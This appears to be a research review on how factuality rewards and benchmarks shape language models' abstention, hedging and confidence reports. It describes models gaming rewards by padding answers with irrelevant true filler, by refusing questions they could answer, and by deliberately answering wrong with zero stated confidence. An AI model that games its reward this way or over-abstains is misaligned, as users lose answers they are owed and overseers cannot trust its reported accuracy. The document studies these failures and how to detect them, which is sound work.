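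Unlike the collapse Che and colleagues describe, this one happens under a reward that strongly favours refusing. The correctness term gives an attempt 3p − 1 on average, where p is the chance of success, and gives a refusal 1, so refusing earns more whenever p is below two thirds. By the stated formula, a well-formatted refusal earns +2 in total. The run that kept answering finished with an average reward of −0.64, so it stayed useful because it did not find a policy that would have earned more. Whether the refusing models were gaming the reward depends on how many of the refused questions they could have answered, and Amatya and colleagues did not make the models attempt those questions.

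The KnowRL checkpoint that its developers released scores higher than the original model on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, because the accuracy metric leaves out refusals. Amatya and colleagues tested both models on 500 of these questions and found that refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0%. The original model got 9 of its 449 attempts right (2.00%), and the trained model got 2 of 35 (5.71%), a rise close to the published gain. Over all 500 questions, accuracy fell from 1.8% to 0.4%.

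The refusals were mostly sensible. They removed 7 right answers and 407 wrong ones, so they help any user for whom a wrong answer does more than about a fiftieth as much harm as a right answer does good. But the published score is misleading because it makes this caution look like a gain in knowledge.

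## Long answers: safe claims, filler and non-answers

A model that writes several paragraphs can avoid the hard parts of a question without refusing to answer it. It can leave out the facts it is least sure of, or pad the answer with facts that nobody disputes. Both raise the usual measure of accuracy for long text without looking like abstention.

### Precision, claim by claim

To measure factual precision, a program splits an answer into separate claims, such as "she was born in Lyon", and searches for evidence on each. A language model then judges whether the evidence supports each claim. If the answer contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them, the answer's precision is S/T.

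Suppose a user asks for a biography of a little-known painter. The model could make ten easy claims, each 90% likely to be true, and ten hard ones about dates and exhibitions, each 30% likely to be true. The table shows the average result if the model drops the hard claims, adds ten true statements about painting in general as filler, or does both.

| Answer | Claims | True | True and about the painter | Precision |
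|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty claims | 20 | 12 | 12 | 60% |
| All twenty plus filler | 30 | 22 | 12 | 73% |
| Easy claims only | 10 | 9 | 9 | 90% |
| Easy claims plus filler | 20 | 19 | 9 | 95% |

The filler adds 13 points but gives the user no information about the painter. Dropping the hard claims adds 30 points, but it leaves the user without three true claims as well as seven false ones.

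Dropping the hard claims is justified for a user who wants only claims that are at least 50% likely to be true, since the hard claims fall short of that. But rewarding precision also discourages claims well above that threshold. A claim lowers expected precision whenever it is less likely to be true than the average claim in the rest of the answer. Once the hard claims are gone, that average is 90%, so even a claim that is 85% likely to be true lowers the score. The answer with the highest expected precision is the single claim the model is most sure of. Forecasters who skip questions to protect an average score face the same incentive.

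A reward of +1 for each true claim and −λ for each false one would restore a fixed threshold, but each true filler claim would also earn +1.

Precision also depends on what the search finds, because a true claim without evidence counts the same as a false one. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the wider web, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers. A precision reward therefore gives well-documented facts higher scores than obscure ones that are equally true.

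### Training on precision

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used precision to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their reward was S/(T + 1), where S is the number of true claims in an answer and T is the total number of claims. Adding 1 avoids dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. It also discourages very short answers, since an answer with only one claim scores at most 0.5, while an answer with ten true claims and no false ones scores 0.91.

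They then tried adding two terms to the reward. The detail term adds a small weight times log(1 + S), and the relevance term adds 0.1 if a language model picks the answer over one from the original model. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
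|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, detail at 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, detail at 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points. The model also gave more supported facts than before, so it hadn't simply shortened its answers. But GPT-4o usually chose the original model's answers over the trained model's, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the trained model including less relevant facts.

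The detail term provides better evidence of filler. With it, precision rose by another 4.8 points while the win rate dropped to 36.9%. Precision should have fallen, because a model that has to find more facts about the same subject should start to run out of ones it knows. When the researchers read the answers, they found more general statements that were true but less relevant. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

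The model also dropped claims earlier in the same project, before reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled ten answers to each training question and fine-tuned the model on the most precise one. Precision rose to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

Adding the relevance term brought the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. But a large enough detail term can outweigh the relevance term. With a detail weight of 0.1, going from 29 to 44 supported claims adds about 0.04 to the reward (using natural logarithms), the same as raising the chance of winning the relevance bonus by 40 points. The win rate fell by only about 9 points, so the extra claims added far more to the reward than the loss of relevance took away.

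The relevance term also measures a judge's general preference, which can favour fuller answers over accurate ones. In the same evaluation, GPT-4o preferred the reasoning model QwQ-32B to its non-reasoning counterpart 68% of the time, even though QwQ's precision was 13 points lower. Chen and colleagues had no human ratings to check either measure against.

### Filler in an independent reproduction

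Amatya and colleagues trained the same base model with Chen and colleagues' reward and four other factuality methods, then compared the resulting models on biographies and open instructions that ask for facts. They also had a language model identify claims irrelevant to the prompt and recalculated precision without crediting them. The recalculated precision is labeled "Filtered" in the table.

| Model | Biographies | Filtered | Instructions | Filtered |
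|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| Chen and colleagues' reward | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

No method was significantly better than the untrained model overall, but Chen and colleagues' reward produced a small, significant gain on biographies. The gain was 0.017 on a filtered score that combines precision with the number of supported claims.

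The other significant gain, FAITH's filtered precision on biographies, comes from one-word answers. The average biography shrank from 274 words to 3 and contained 0.4 supported claims. FAITH's supervised stage trains on short quiz answers, and the biographies were already three words long before reinforcement learning began, so the model did not find this exploit during reinforcement learning. FAITH's score on instructions is low because an answer with no claims counts as 0% precise. Leaving those answers out raises the score from 10.1% to 78.1%.

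For the models that wrote long answers, filtering lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on instructions. These figures are upper bounds because the filter also removed relevant claims. In an audit of 300 claims, the two human annotators confirmed 99% of the filter's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones, counting only claims on which they agreed with each other.

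After training with Chen and colleagues' reward, 36% of biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims. This doesn't show that the reward caused them, since the share was between 36% and 46% for every method that gave long answers. On biographies, filtering lowered the untrained model's score by 6.8 points and the score of the model trained with this reward by 4.1. On instructions, the trained model lost more than the untrained one, 15.3 points compared with 12.7.

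This run was also too short to show what the reward does over full training. It used about a tenth of the published number of steps and updated only a small set of added weights. The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80.

The reward can still favor an answer that avoids the question. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained without the relevance term said it might not have any information about him, explained what garden designers do, and named three famous ones. The precision term gave this answer 0.93, compared with an average of about 0.35 for an ordinary biography. The model may have been honest about its ignorance, but the high score came from the filler, since a plain "I don't know" contains no claims and would have scored 0.

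### Rewarding coverage

Another remedy is to reward a model for including the facts that a good answer needs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, build a checklist for each question. They sample eight answers from the original model, extract the claims, keep those that Wikipedia supports, and discard duplicates and unimportant details. One part of the reward measures how much of the checklist the new answer covers and whether it contradicts any item. Another part averages a truthfulness score over all the claims in the answer.

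The truthfulness score alone produced the pattern in the painter example. On LongWiki, a benchmark built from Wikipedia articles, it raised a 14-billion-parameter model's precision from 43.5% to 72.4%. Recall, which here compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32, fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. On two other benchmarks, recall rose slightly, but a judge preferred the model's answers to the original model's only 37% and 15% of the time.

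The checklist alone had the opposite weakness. Recall on LongWiki rose to 67.8%, but precision fell to 42.4% because a false claim outside the checklist was not penalized. Combining the rewards raised recall to 68.1% and precision to 55.2%. A checklist gives no credit for off-topic facts, so it removes the direct incentive for filler. But it contains only facts that the original model produced in one of its eight answers, so the model gets no coverage reward for harder facts that it might have recalled with more effort.

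Coverage rewards can also lead to padding. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions. A language model graded each answer against a rubric, a weighted list of things the answer should contain. The researchers then used a stricter measure of precision, the share of sentences that were both correct and necessary.

| Reward | Rubric coverage | Precision | Length relative to original | Win rate |
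|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.5 | 4.3% |
| Coverage combined with precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

When coverage was the only reward, the model wrote almost four times as much, and a judge without the rubric nearly always preferred the original answers. Adding two criteria, that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct, made little difference, perhaps because a model can fail two of many criteria and still earn most of the points.

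Combining coverage and precision in a harmonic mean worked much better. A harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a long answer can't make up for padding by covering more of the rubric. With a simple average, the model sacrificed coverage for precision, reaching 55.3% precision but only 26.2% coverage.

This reward relies on judging whether each sentence is necessary, which is difficult. The training grader's verdicts on necessity correlated only moderately with those of stronger models (0.53, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness). The formula also counts precision by sentence, so a model could in theory raise its score by merging wrong sentences, though this is inferred from the formula rather than from observed behaviour. If four of ten sentences are wrong and the rest are right and necessary, precision is 60%. Combining the four errors into one long sentence would leave six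 good sentences out of seven and raise precision to 86%.

### Graders that credit vague or multiple answers

A vague claim is easier to get right than a specific one, but claim-level precision counts both equally. Amatya and colleagues cite a biography that says the singer Mindy Smith had performed "at festivals and venues across the United States". The checker marked this as supported, just as it would a correct claim that named the venue and the year. In another biography, it counted the statement that a woman was a community leader as two supported claims.

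Graders that work from a rubric can also accept less than the rubric requires. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the grader used in training with three stronger ones. The training grader gave credit when an answer only partly met a criterion, implied content without stating it, or loosely matched the topic. Models exploited these errors more as training went on. Using a stronger grader in training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

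Automatic matching of short answers can reward a model for giving several answers at once. FAITH trains its reward model on labels that count a reply as correct if it contains the reference answer or is contained in it. Under that rule, "either Lyon or Marseille" counts as correct when the answer is Lyon. A model that gives each city a 50% chance could double its expected score by naming both.

FAITH's own model gave one-word answers instead, so it did not exploit this opportunity. The evidence that models learn to hedge to score well with a lenient grader is therefore indirect. These studies show that graders reward vague and incomplete text and that models exploit lenient grading, but none shows that a model learned specifically to add qualifying phrases or list alternatives.

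### Confidence for each sentence

A model that states its confidence in each sentence can include a doubtful fact and warn the reader about it. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A language model with access to reference documents rates each sentence's factuality. The reward compares this rating with the stated confidence, using a version of the logarithmic score, and averages the result over the answer.

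In one test, the model wrote its own answer and rated its confidence in it. In the other, it rated sentences in a fixed text, so it couldn't improve its score by choosing easier claims. On the fixed text, with questions about topics from real chatbot conversations, a Llama model trained only on examples had a Brier score of 0.091 and a calibration error of 0.152. Reinforcement learning with GRPO reduced these to 0.057 and 0.025. The rank correlation between confidence and factuality rose from 0.51 to 0.57, so the ratings also became more informative.

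This version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which made models overconfident in other experiments. Averaging over many sentences may weaken that effect, because each sentence's correctness then has little influence on the standard deviation.

When the model writes its own text, the reward still favours safe sentences. The published code gives up to 31.6 points for accurate confidence in a sentence and up to 1.5 more if the sentence is true. The values below follow from that code, assuming each sentence is either wholly true or wholly false.

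| Sentence | Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to be true | 10 | 33.1 |
| 70% likely to be true | 7 | 28.6 |
| Certain to be false | 0 | 31.6 |

A model can therefore raise its average reward by replacing a useful but doubtful sentence with a truism. It can also do so by substituting an obvious falsehood and giving it zero confidence, which is deliberate failure at the level of a single sentence. A sincere sentence earns more than such a falsehood only if it is at least about 95% likely to be true, because the bonus for truth is so small.

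Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found no sign that their models had learned to write falsehoods. Answers kept their length, factuality and variety, and the researchers found no systematic repetition or copying in a check of 100 answers per method. The checks did not cover relevance or specificity, so a page of varied, correct facts about immigration law would pass all of them even if the question was about Leon Wildes.

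### Non-answers when silence costs nothing

A model can learn to write text with no answer in it when its reward does not penalize abstaining. In *Better Call Reward*, for example, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for length and for the number of citations and legal terms. The reward did not score correctness or confidence, so the experiment does not test confidence rewards.

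The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". On 320 test questions, the share of replies with a usable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9% after training, and overall accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. On one question about a consumer contract, the original model answered correctly in two words, while the trained model wrote 203 words, starting with an explanation of the relevant clause, without giving an answer.

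Accuracy on answered questions rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, but the second figure is based on only about 35 answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 79%. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the model kept its ability and answered selectively. On a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy on answered questions fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, the latter based on one right answer out of five.

The model may have run out of space for its answers rather than learned to withhold them. Replies were limited to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the answer had to come last, but the reward kept rising with length beyond that limit. By the second half of training, replies averaged 250 tokens. Sahoo and Shenk call the collapse strategic in their conference abstract but leave both possibilities open in their full paper. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help to distinguish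 between the two explanations.

Their proof that never answering is optimal has a similar limitation. It assumes that a model can write equally long and lawyerly text with or without an answer, and both versions then earn the same reward. Never answering earns more only when compared with a policy that sometimes gives short answers. The reward therefore favours long replies whether or not they end with an answer, unless the limit forces a choice between length and an answer.

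Sahoo and Shenk propose asking for the answer first and no longer rewarding length beyond what fits within the limit. They also suggest rewarding correctness. Any positive weight would make it worthwhile to add a right answer to an essay that has room for one. A bare "Answer: Yes" would need a weight above about 2 to compete, because it scores about −1.1 on surface features, while replies late in training averaged about 1.0. Penalizing replies that contain no answer would be simpler because it doesn't require knowing the right one. But a random yes or no would avoid that penalty as well as a reasoned answer would, so the model would again have a reason to guess.

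## Abstention and hedging in released models

In the training experiments, researchers set the reward themselves, so they could check whether refusing to answer earned a model more reward. With released models, outsiders usually see only the answers. They can measure how often a model declines a question and how often it is wrong, but they have to infer what its training rewarded.

### How benchmarks score an abstention

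Some of the most detailed public figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Models answer without search or other tools. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy.

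Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three numbers for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model gets right. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, with abstentions counted as 0. Wrong answers therefore carry a penalty of 1, and answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above the 50% threshold. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right.

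A partly right answer counts as neither right nor wrong, so a vague reply can avoid the penalty for an error. A plain "I don't know" also avoids it, so the net score does not reward vagueness more than abstention.

The hallucination rate is misleading on its own because a model that refuses every question scores a perfect 0%. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the original version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. It has only about a billion parameters, and models of that size usually know few facts. Its low rate shows that it rarely gives a wrong answer, but not whether it also declines questions it could get right.

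Google's factuality benchmark reports accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions, which rises when a model skips doubtful ones. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 declined 13% of the questions and got 64.3% of its attempts right, or 55.7% of the whole set.

### Current results

At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on version 1.1, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. If a is the share of right answers and h is the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers is h(1 − a) and the net score is a − h(1 − a). Any two of the published numbers therefore give the rest. The table shows rounded percentages of questions. Some entries are bounds, inferred from a model's rank outside the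 top three on another measure.

| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | at most 66 | at most 18 | at least 16 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | at most 48 | 2 to 4 | at least 50 | at most 46 |

Out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gets about 9 more right than Carbon and about 17 more wrong. It is the better choice for a user who thinks a wrong answer does less than about 0.54 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which corresponds to an abstention threshold of 35%. Carbon is better for users with a higher threshold.

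These figures do not show whether Carbon or Argon abstains too often. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, Carbon's abstentions lower its net score only if it would have answered more than half of those questions correctly. Fable 5.1's higher accuracy shows that the questions can be answered, but not that Carbon could answer them.

Scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, most frontier models scored below zero, and the best scored only slightly above it (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The top score on the original version had reached 33 by April 2026 and 44 by September.

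In 2025, Anthropic's models led because they hallucinated least, while OpenAI's and xAI's relied on higher accuracy. A year later, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy but a hallucination rate of about 69%, and Google's models had the two lowest rates.

### Large changes between releases

A model's willingness to answer can change greatly between releases. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. In the April 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 56% of the questions correctly and its successor did no better, so greater knowledge cannot explain the drop. The newer model must have declined, or only partly answered, many questions of the kind the older one got wrong. It may also have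 declined some that the older one got right.

*GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. If accuracy had risen from 56% to 60%, for example, wrong answers would have fallen from about 40% of all questions to about 20%.

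A rise in accuracy is reassuring but does not rule out over-abstention. Suppose a new model knows the answers to an additional 8% of the test questions, but declines to answer half that many questions despite knowing the answers. Its accuracy still rises by 4 points. Only a question-by-question comparison, or a test that makes the model answer, would reveal the needless abstentions.

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 answers slightly more often than Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the original questions and got 67.2% right, while Fable 5 got 65.4% right. Of the questions that each model did not get right, Fable 5.1 answered 72.6% wrongly and Fable 5 answered 63.6% wrongly. Right and wrong answers therefore both rose by about 1.8 percentage points of all questions, and the net score stayed level. On balance, half of the additional answers were right, which is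 the break-even rate for a penalty of 1.

In the same figures, right and wrong answers together make up 91.0% of the questions, 2.4 points less than the attempt rate. The difference is presumably incomplete answers that are partly right, so this model seldom gives a reply between right and wrong on short factual questions.

### What the overall index rewards

Developers also compete on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index does not use the net score. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A model therefore gains

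10a + 5(1 − h)

index points from this benchmark. This formula has a different abstention threshold from the net score, and the threshold depends on how the model does on the other questions.

Suppose a model answers a small extra share ε of the questions instead of declining them, with a chance p of being right on each. Its accuracy rises by pε, which adds 10pε points. Its hallucination rate rises by (1 − p + hp)ε/(1 − a), partly because of the new errors and partly because each right answer shrinks the pool of questions that the model did not get right. Weighing the gain against five times this rise shows that answering pays only if

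p(3 − 2a − h) > 1.

The threshold is about 58% for Carbon (a = 0.59, h = 0.11) and about 100% for Fable 5.1 (a = 0.68, h = 0.69). Fable 5.1 would therefore gain no index points by answering a question it would otherwise have declined, even if the answer were certain to be right. Changing 1% of its questions from wrong to declined would add 0.156 points, slightly more than the 0.150 points from changing them from wrong to right.

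This follows arithmetically from the weights and is not evidence that any developer has tuned a model to them. But a developer who did so would get a model that declines questions it can answer and scores higher on the index. There is some evidence that developers have not trained on the published questions, which would be a cruder kind of gaming. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated and differed by only 0.2 points on average.

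### Unanswerable questions and withheld answers

Recognizing that a question has no answer is a different skill from declining a question whose answer the model doesn't know. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tests the first skill, among others, and found that reasoning models were poor at declining unanswerable questions. Mohamadi and colleagues cite it as one of several studies in which reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards made models abstain less. This fits the earlier experiment in which such training nearly eliminated refusals of impossible mathematics problems. Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience have fallen since then, but all its questions have answers, so the fall does not show that newer models have learned to decline unanswerable ones.

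Over-abstention is harder to document because researchers need to know what the model would have answered. The released KnowRL checkpoint refuses extremely often, but it is a small research model and most of its refusals were sensible.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, recorded eight models' answers even to questions on which they later abstained. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing that another step would follow. It then saw its own answer and chose either to show it to a fictitious user or to replace it with "I don't know".

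Four of the models, including GPT-4o, answered without step-by-step reasoning. They abstained on 9% to 72% of questions in a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, and on 6% to 83% in MMLU-Pro, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. All four abstained more often when their answer was wrong, but only by 3 to 22 percentage points. The four reasoning models abstained on 4% to 46% of questions across four benchmarks, and they also abstained more often when their answer was wrong, by a similar 5 to 26 points.

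These ranges imply that the most cautious model on MMLU-Pro withheld at least about 67% of its right answers, because it abstained on 83% of the questions overall and at most 22 points less often when it was right.

That may not be over-abstention. No model in this group got more than 49.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, and abstentions were more common after wrong answers, so fewer than half of the withheld answers were right. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, withholding all of those answers was better than giving them all. The model's weakness was that it could hardly tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so avoiding errors also meant withholding many right answers.

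On the SimpleQA questions, accuracy reached 64.8%, so some models may have withheld answers that were more often right than wrong, but the ranges are too wide to be sure. Multiple-choice questions also make models seem to withhold more knowledge than they do, because some right answers were lucky guesses.

### Safety refusals

A model may also refuse to answer a factual question because the topic could be dangerous, even if it knows the answer. Counting such refusals as abstentions would overstate how much the model doesn't know, or how readily it abstains when unsure.

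When a safety system flags a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, it can route the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this on about 8% of tasks across its index, mostly science questions, including some from AA-Omniscience, and kept the substitute answers in Fable 5's results. The published abstention rate therefore reflects both models, and a question that Fable 5 did not answer for safety reasons can be scored as a right or wrong answer by Opus 4.8 rather than as an abstention.

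*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the substitute answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A study of over-abstention that included those subjects would mostly measure the safety system unless it separated safety refusals from other abstentions.

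### Response to stated penalties

If a model considers the penalty for a wrong answer when deciding whether to abstain, it should abstain more often as the penalty rises. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this on 11 released models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, using school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions. The prompt allowed the model to abstain, told it to maximize its expected score, and set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points.

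Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. In some cases, accuracy fell as the penalty rose. A model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time averages 0.8 points at a penalty of 1 and 0.4 at a penalty of 5, but −1.6 at 25 and −9.1 at 100. At the two higher penalties, it would score higher by refusing every question.

Overconfidence could explain part of this. With a penalty of 100, the abstention threshold is about 99%, so a model that is 99.5% sure of every answer should still answer every question. But Mohamadi and colleagues found that models sometimes expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and answered anyway, which suggests that they had not learned to abstain when unsure.

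The wording of a prompt can affect abstention more than these penalties did. GPT-5-mini attempted nearly all of SimpleQA once the prompt removed the penalty for errors. In Kumaran's experiment, abstention rates fell overall when the prompt no longer included a cautionary clause. In both cases, some of the models had often abstained before the change. The 11 models tested on rising penalties almost never abstained, so to respond to the penalties they would have had to start abstaining more.

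These results are evidence against the idea that models abstain strategically by calculating the best response to the payoffs in their prompts. They don't rule out that models abstain out of habit because training rewarded it. The 11 models are also older than those at the top of the current AA-Omniscience results. That benchmark uses a single scoring rule, so it can't show whether Carbon or Argon would answer more if errors were penalized less.

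### Confidence and commitment

Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will show or withhold an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. For each model and benchmark, he calculated two AUROC values from the same confidence ratings. The first measures how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, and the second measures how well they separated answers the model later showed from those it withheld.

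The second value was higher by 0.16 on average, across 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and rating scale. When Kumaran made the same comparison using the models' internal probabilities for the answer options, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero. In the models without step-by-step reasoning, these internal probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROC values of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

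The difference of 0.16 alone does not prove that confidence measures something besides correctness. A model could honestly estimate its chance of being right and withhold every answer below 60%. Its confidence would then perfectly predict whether it answers, but would predict correctness only as well as the estimate allows.

To address this objection, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the internal probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision to show or withhold an answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. He concludes that stated confidence contains a separate component, a readiness to commit to the answer.

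A simpler explanation also fits much of this result. If a model bases both its confidence rating and its decision on the same noisy estimate of its own accuracy, the noise will predict the decision but carry no information about correctness. Calling the remainder "readiness to commit" then adds little. Under either explanation, the confidence rating a user sees depends partly on something unrelated to whether the answer is right.

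Evidence from Google's open model Gemma 4 supports a close link between the model's confidence and whether it abstains. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity just after it had answered, before it was told that it could abstain. The classifiers predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of up to 0.94, but predicted correctness with only about 0.66. Pushing the activity along a direction associated with stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained. Training that rewards stated confidence might therefore shift abstention as a side effect, and training on abstention might shift stated confidence, though this experiment involved no such training.

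Ordinary training on human or simulated preferences may make a model commit more strongly to its answers without changing its beliefs much. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) studied deceptive answers and measured commitment as how strongly a model would defend them if challenged. After preference fine-tuning without confidence ratings or instructions to deceive, the share of these answers with high commitment rose from 5% to 40% on one test set and from 8% to 37% on another. The models' reported beliefs changed little. In 78% of comparisons between two such answers, readers said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment. A reward based on readers' preferences could therefore train a model to hedge less than its beliefs justify, whereas a badly designed confidence reward might encourage too much hedging.

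### What developers would have to disclose

Developers rarely publish the rewards they train with, so outsiders cannot tell from benchmark results why a model declines a question. Gemini 4 Carbon may have left 37% of AA-Omniscience without a full answer because it lacked the knowledge. Google may also have trained it to decline because it judged that errors harm users more than missing answers do. Or a flaw in the reward may have made declining easier than trying.

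To separate them, a developer would have to publish the points awarded for right, wrong, partly right and declined answers, along with any preference model or rubric that scores cautious wording. These determine the abstention threshold that training aimed for. It would also have to report how often the model is right when made to answer the questions it declined, counting safety refusals separately.

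Suppose a developer disclosed a penalty of 3 for wrong answers and no reward for abstaining, so that answering earns more than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above 75%. If the model were made to answer the questions it had declined and got 10% right, ignorance would explain the abstentions. If it got 60% right, the penalty would explain them, and users who can tolerate more errors could reasonably object to that penalty. If it got 85% right, the penalty could not explain them, because answering would have earned more.

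Only a record of training could then show what had happened. If total reward kept rising while the model declined more of the questions that an earlier version had answered correctly, another part of the reward might be favouring refusal. The model might also have collapsed as it did in the work of Che and colleagues, where reward rose even though answering the easy questions would have earned more. To distinguish the two, the developer would have to publish the reward on the questions that the earlier version had answered correctly, and the share of them that the model answered at each stage of training.

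## Tests that tell honest uncertainty from gaming

Even a developer with full access to a model and its training records needs specific tests for gaming, because a model that games its reward can score higher than an honest one on the usual measures of confidence.

### A comparison on 100 questions

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 50 easy questions correctly and a 30% chance on each of 50 hard ones. An honest version tries every question and reports 90% confidence on the easy ones and 30% on the hard ones. A blanket hedger also tries every question but always reports 60%. A third version does the same as the honest one on the easy half but deliberately answers the hard half wrong, with 0% confidence. The table shows their average results.

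| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Correctness minus Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.81 | 0.450 |
| Blanket hedging | 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 0.360 |
| Deliberate failure | 0.45 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.95 | 0.405 |

The honest model, the hedger and the model that fails deliberately are all perfectly calibrated. The Brier score and AUROC both rate the hedger below the honest model, but they rate the deliberately failing model above it, because a model can easily predict that an answer it gets wrong on purpose will be wrong. The honest model's 60 right and 40 wrong answers form 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,575 pairs and ties in 750. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is 1,950/2,400, or about 0.81. The deliberately failing model replaces the 15 right answers given at 30% confidence with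 wrong ones at 0%, which raises AUROC by removing most of the ties.

The combined reward of Damani and colleagues, correctness minus the Brier score, ranks the honest model first. But a developer choosing between the two flawed models by this reward alone would pick the one that deliberately fails half the questions over the one that hedges on every question, although the hedger gets 15 more questions right.

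Now suppose models may abstain and a wrong answer loses one point, so the abstention threshold is 50%. One model abstains only on the hard half of the questions, and another also abstains on 40 of the easy ones.

| Questions declined | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on attempts | Score | Right when forced to answer the declined questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hard | 45 | 5 | 90% | 40 | 15 of 50 (30%) |
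| 50 hard, 40 easy | 9 | 1 | 90% | 8 | 51 of 90 (57%) |

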